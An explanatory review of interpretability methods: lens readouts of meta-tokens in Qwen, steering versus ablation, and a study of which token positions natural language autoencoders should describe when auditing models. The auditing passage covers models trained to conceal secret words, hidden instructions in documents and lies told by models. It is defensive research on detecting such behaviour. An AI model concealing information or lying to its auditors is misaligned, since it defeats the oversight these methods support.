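Even when half of a list is junk, filtering it can remove informative entries. A researcher who kept only English words, or skipped line breaks, would have missed the Chinese phrases in the J-lens readouts of Qwen 3.6 27B. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* reports four of them, including "什么意思" (roughly "what does this mean"). They appear on text whose meaning or genre is unclear, such as lines of verse, crossword clues and gibberish, and more often on punctuation than on words.

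In one example, the phrases appeared at the line break after a line about a drummer boy marching, and "song" or "poem" followed soon afterward. The phrases became much rarer when the researchers added text that made the context clear, so they are unlikely to be attractor tokens, which would appear either way. The researchers call them meta-tokens because they seem to describe what the model is doing rather than what the text is about.

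To test whether the phrases matter, the researchers pushed the states away from the corresponding J-lens directions. They used six prompts containing puns, rhymes or requests for wordplay, with 50 responses to each. Normally, Qwen recognises "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" as a pun. In their example of a steered response, it earnestly listed the health benefits of eggs. Across the prompts, this steering reduced recognition of the context more than steering with a random vector did.

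The evidence is still preliminary. The researchers chose prompts on which the meta-tokens were prominent, and steering at any single position had no effect. They also increased the strength separately for each vector until the responses stopped making sense, so they may have used a lower strength for the random vector. Most importantly, removing the directions had very little effect.

That last result can occur even if the model uses the signal, so the usual reading of a failed ablation, that the directions don't matter, may be wrong here. A J-lens direction is only an estimate of the direction the model uses. Suppose both directions have length 1 and the cosine between them is 0.3. Removing the component along the J-lens direction d leaves 1 − 0.3² = 0.91 of the original signal, a reduction of only 9%. Cancelling the whole signal would require subtracting 3.3 times d, which would also shift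 the state by 3.2 units in directions unrelated to the signal. Strong steering can therefore work where ablation fails, but it is also more likely to disrupt something else in the model.

The team also found a token that was informative even though its own direction had no effect. When Qwen has to find the least common multiple of 27 and 90, the J-lens shows "gcd", for greatest common divisor. One way to get the answer is to multiply the numbers and divide by that divisor, which is 9:

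27 × 90 / 9 = 270

Editing the J-lens direction for "gcd" didn't show that the model uses that direction. The researchers then estimated a direction for each value of the divisor by averaging the model's states across problems with that divisor. Replacing the direction for 9 with the one for 3 could make the model answer 810, which is 27 × 90 / 3. The "gcd" token was therefore a correct clue to what the model was calculating, even though the calculation used directions other than the token's own.

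It is unclear whether the Chinese phrases help Qwen interpret ambiguous text or only appear when it is uncertain. The review's author leans towards thinking they reflect something real, but a search for more meta-tokens found nothing as interesting. Filtering out odd tokens probably loses little in most cases, but it is safer to look at the full list first.

### Choosing where to read

Formatting can also dominate because the researcher reads the wrong position. This matters most for slow methods such as natural language autoencoders, in which one model describes a state in a short paragraph and another tries to rebuild the state from the description. Each description takes about 130 tokens to write, so it is too slow to write one for every token of a long transcript.

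Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, described every token position to find out which ones were worth reading. They produced 4.7 million descriptions using four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. A language model then judged whether each description mentioned the threat an auditor would look for, such as an instruction hidden in a document or a word the model being studied had learned to conceal.

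On three of the four datasets, only 1% to 30% of positions gave a relevant description. The paper also cites Bowkis and Africa (2026), who found that descriptions at generic positions mostly concern the format of the text. An auditor who samples a few such positions could wrongly conclude that the model represents little besides format.

The descriptions contained information that wasn't in the text. The researchers trained separate versions of each model to conceal "moon", "ship" or "snow", and gave them the same prompts, none of which contained those words. Where the text was identical across versions, the descriptions included the version's own secret word at 12% to 25% of positions and another version's word at no more than 2.8%. This comparison is a strong control because the versions differ only in the secret word, so a method that only paraphrased the prompt would give the same description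 for each.

Choosing which positions to read by how unusual the model's internal activity is can produce irrelevant descriptions. Torrielli and colleagues tested 13 signals of unusual activity. For five combinations of model and dataset, the best single signal always ranked a token with massive activations first, and the description at that token was never relevant. The next layer receives much the same input from such tokens in every text, so there is little about the threat to describe.

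A ranking based only on chat structure usually did better. It used each token's place in the transcript and whether the token belonged to the user, the model or the template. For hidden instructions, reading the top 5% of positions found a relevant description 99.5% as often as reading every position, and for secret words the figure was 95.8%. Random positions gave 76.1% and 59.4%, respectively. On a dataset of lies told by the models, where the evidence was spread over the conversation, the figure for the structural ranking was 81.3%.

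The ranking was trained on labelled examples, and each dataset puts the threat in a fixed part of the conversation, so the ranking may do worse on long agent transcripts, where a problem could occur anywhere. The judge also checked only whether a description was relevant, not whether it was true.

### A checking procedure

Suppose a lens shows a newline, a tag or an unexpected word at some position. These six checks start with the cheapest:

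1. Report the full ranking before filtering it. Include the scores of the top 50 tokens, the entropy and the rank of any word you expected. This catches meta-tokens that a filter would discard, numbers hidden below a marker, and nearly flat lists that look like predictions. It misses content that the lens can't decode at any rank.

2. Compare the list with lists from unrelated prompts at the same layer and the same kind of position. A token that appears everywhere says little about this prompt, so this check catches attractor tokens mistaken for thoughts. It can't tell whether the model needs the token's direction as a constant, as LLaMA2 needs its massive activations.

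3. Vary the template while keeping the content the same. If the odd token changes with the chat markers or the wording, it probably reflects the format. This would have exposed the arrow that ranked above "cat" in a fine-tuned Qwen model. It misses biases that all templates share, and a token that comes from the format may still sit at a position that stores content.

4. Use a second lens with different assumptions, such as the J-lens alongside the logit lens. Disagreement is a warning that the readout may be responsible for the token. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both lenses use the same unembedding matrix and would share a bias towards tokens with long rows. A tuned lens can also erase a real intermediate word, as it would with "flower".

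5. Patch the whole state from a prompt with different content, and then one from an unrelated prompt. This catches an unreadable state mistaken for an empty one, and the second patch shows whether the effect depends on content or only on the format. It doesn't show which part of the state matters. A patch with no effect may also mean that the model can get the same information from another position.

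6. Ablate the token's direction and compare the result with random changes of the same size, on several tasks. This catches a readable word that the model doesn't use, and an odd token or badly named feature whose direction does affect the output. It can miss a direction that the lens has estimated poorly, as may have happened with the meta-tokens, or one whose loss other components make up for.

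Once the lenses exist, the first four checks need only ordinary runs of the model, so a researcher can apply them to every position. For the last two, it makes sense to choose a few positions of each kind, including the template tokens just before the reply, without first looking at the decoded words. Otherwise most of the tests will go to the positions with the most readable words, and an unreadable state that matters could go untested.
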